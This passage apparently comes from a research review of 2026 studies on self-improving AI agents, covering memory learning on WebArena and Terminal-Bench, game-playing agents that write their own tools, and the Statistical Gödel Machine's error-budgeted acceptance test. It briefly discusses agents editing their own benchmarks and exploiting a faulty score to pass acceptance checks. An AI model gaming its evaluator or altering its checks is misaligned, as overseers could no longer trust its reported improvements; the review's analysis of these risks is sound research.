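Task order had a larger effect. The WebArena benchmark starts with easier tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the average score by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the score was 4.5 points below that of the agent without memory.

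Bad lessons help explain the drop. The model that wrote the memories lacked the information that the agent could only use a browser, so it recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't reach. In another case, a map site failed to load and the agent estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. The estimate was occasionally accepted as correct, so the trick entered memory and spread to later tasks. The earlier it appeared in a run, the more often the agent used it.

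Giving the memory writer the scoring criteria, error messages and a better description of the environment raised the score on one shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent reached without memory. Across the shuffled orders, these changes recovered about 31% of the loss.

### Agents that did improve on held-out tests

Two other 2026 studies found gains on held-out tests. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had models play chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. After each round of games, the model could revise the Python tools, strategies and notes it would use in later rounds. An edit had to run properly to be kept, but it didn't have to raise the score.

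In the harder chess setting, Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% on held-out games at the start and averaged 73.3% over the last five of 21 tests. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from near zero to 36.9%. Each test had only 12 held-out games, so individual scores are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such large and lasting gains. Several other models stayed near their starting scores, and a few got worse.

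Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks several moves ahead, and then repaired it after losses. For instance, after failing to win an endgame in which it was ahead, it gave the engine more time for endgames. A better engine helps in every later game, but advice about one kind of terminal task may never apply again.

The study's name refers to how much an agent improves for the money it spends on learning:

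plasticity = (later held-out score − starting score) / learning cost

The main figures are calculated from a fitted curve, up to the point where the gains level off. Averaged over the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233 and Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest score. The ranking depends on the task. On NetHack, Sol got worse while Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its score.

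Agents also had to use what they had saved. GPT-5.6 Luna used none of its saved tools or notes in about 98% of the chess decisions where they were relevant, while the strongest improvers ignored theirs in only 2 to 6%. Claude Opus 4.8 used its saved tools and notes as often as the strongest improvers but gained much less, so frequent use alone wasn't enough to produce large gains.

The missing score check also hurt Opus 5's performance at Go, which improved substantially until an error in one of the model's tools caused a sharp drop at the last test. Singh and colleagues note that they didn't separate the benefit of playing experience from that of extra time to write tools. A model might have written much of a chess engine without playing any games first.

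The other study is about customer service. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, an agent whose memory includes skills, rules for when to show each skill, and a list of unfinished goals. A separate agent, which never changes, reads failed attempts and edits that memory.

On 86 held-out retail tasks, the agent scored 54.1% with the starting memory. In three runs of the search, every edited memory that the agent loaded raised this score by 9 to 17 points. Two runs with the unchanged starting memory differed by zero on average, with a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, so the larger gains are well beyond the variation between repeated runs.

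Much of the improvement came from reducing one common failure, in which the agent ended a conversation that required a change to the shop's database without making any change. This happened in 42% of such conversations without Recuris and 16% with it.

### Why some studies find gains and others don't

In the positive studies, agents had more chances to find an edit that helped on many tasks. A chess engine works in every game, and a list of unfinished goals helps with most customer requests. Terminal-Bench tasks have much less in common. In thirteen runs on Terminal-Bench, Recuris accepted no edits intended for use across tasks, which fits the results from Zeng and colleagues.

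The studies also differed in the models they used. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most at the board games, but none of them was in the replication study. GPT-5.6 Luna was in both studies. It showed no reliable improvement at the board games. In the replication study, no method raised its average Terminal-Bench score by more than 3.6 points, although it made real gains on some of the other benchmarks. Stronger models may write edits with larger effects, which would also be easier to identify.

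Selecting good edits can't explain the gains in these two studies. The game-playing agents kept edits without checking the score, and Recuris's selection rule was too coarse to help much because it used only 10 to 14 tasks, on which two tests of the same memory could differ by up to 12 points. In a fourth run, Yu and colleagues ignored the rule's results on those tasks, and all three edited memories still beat the starting memory by 14.5 to 18.0 points.

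This limits how far the Resolution Hypothesis applies. An agent doesn't need an accurate selection rule when most of its edits are good, or when one of them fixes a widespread fault. Accurate selection matters when helpful and harmful edits are mixed and each changes the score by only a few points. Running the strongest models on Terminal-Bench with repeated validation would help show whether better proposals or better selection matters more there.

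### Checking abilities after every update

An agent can make useful edits and later undo them, which a final score doesn't show. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore saved a copy of the agent's memory before learning and after each of five updates, then tested every copy on held-out trading tasks. Their benchmark tests whether a lesson works on new tasks, survives unrelated learning and changes when the market's rule changes.

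SkillBoost, the method that generalized best, lost about two thirds of its advantage when the new tasks differed more from the ones it had learned from. Between the second and fifth updates, its performance on an earlier skill fell in 21.3% of cases, compared with 23.6% for an agent that learned nothing. No method reliably revised an outdated rule.

The team also examined how agents accepted edits, and found that validation and held-out results agreed on only about 56% of comparisons. Adding safeguards against regressions cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% of decisions, but increased missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards mostly worked by making agents accept fewer edits, and validation became no better at predicting held-out results.

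### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test for deciding which edits a self-improving system should accept. The test requires statistical evidence that an edit helps, where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a mathematical proof. It is designed to limit the chance that the system accepts any edit that fails to improve it over its whole lifetime of edits.

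Before test number *k*, the system locks the current version, the candidate and the scoring method, and sets a permitted error rate αₖ. It then compares the two versions on fresh random samples of tasks and accepts the candidate only if the evidence for an improvement is significant at that rate. Every test uses up its share of the error budget, even if the candidate fails.

The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate error rates. With a lifetime limit of δ, one suitable schedule is

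αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the rates add up to at most δ however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth only 0.045%.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can't change the evaluator or the record of past tests. SICA wouldn't meet this condition because its benchmarks are editable. The guarantee also applies only to the score and tasks chosen in advance. If the score has a fault like SpreadsheetBench's, an agent that gets better at exploiting the fault can pass the test because its score has improved.

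### What stricter acceptance costs

For one simple version of the test, enough paired comparisons to detect a true improvement of μ with probability 1 − β is

n > (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Confirming a small improvement can take many comparisons. To have an 80% chance of accepting a 3.4-point improvement, the first test would need about 17,600 comparisons and the tenth about 28,300. On Terminal-Bench's 18 validation tasks, the first test would mean running both versions nearly a thousand times on every task. A more efficient test could need far fewer comparisons.

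Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on simple numerical programs whose true quality they knew. When a short screening test decided which edits to keep, 76.5% of the searches accepted at least one edit that didn't help. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none of 2,000 searches did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed nearly nine times as many evaluations. Testing every edit at the ordinary 5% significance level worked equally well and required fewer evaluations.

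In simulations with random edits, the strict error budget blocked useful changes. With one set of large improvements, searches under the strict budget accepted an average of 5.03 helpful edits, compared with 5.36 under the ordinary 5% rule, and used about 20% more evaluations. Most of the false acceptances it prevented were edits with no effect, so preventing them improved performance only slightly.

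The strict schedule affected small improvements more. An edit that beat the old version in 55% of comparisons and lost the other 45% had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the ordinary level, but only 4.6% at the tenth test of the strict schedule. Even the best possible test at that strict level would have accepted it only 14.6% of the time with the 512 comparisons available.

The method has not yet been tried on a coding agent. In its only full learning run, it accepted one change to the training of an image classifier, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It then rejected a second change that made almost no difference.

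The expected total number of accepted edits is finite, however long the run, if every test has a similar, limited amount of evidence and the permitted error rates keep shrinking in this way. The system would eventually stop changing, even if useful edits remained, unless it gathered more evidence for later tests.
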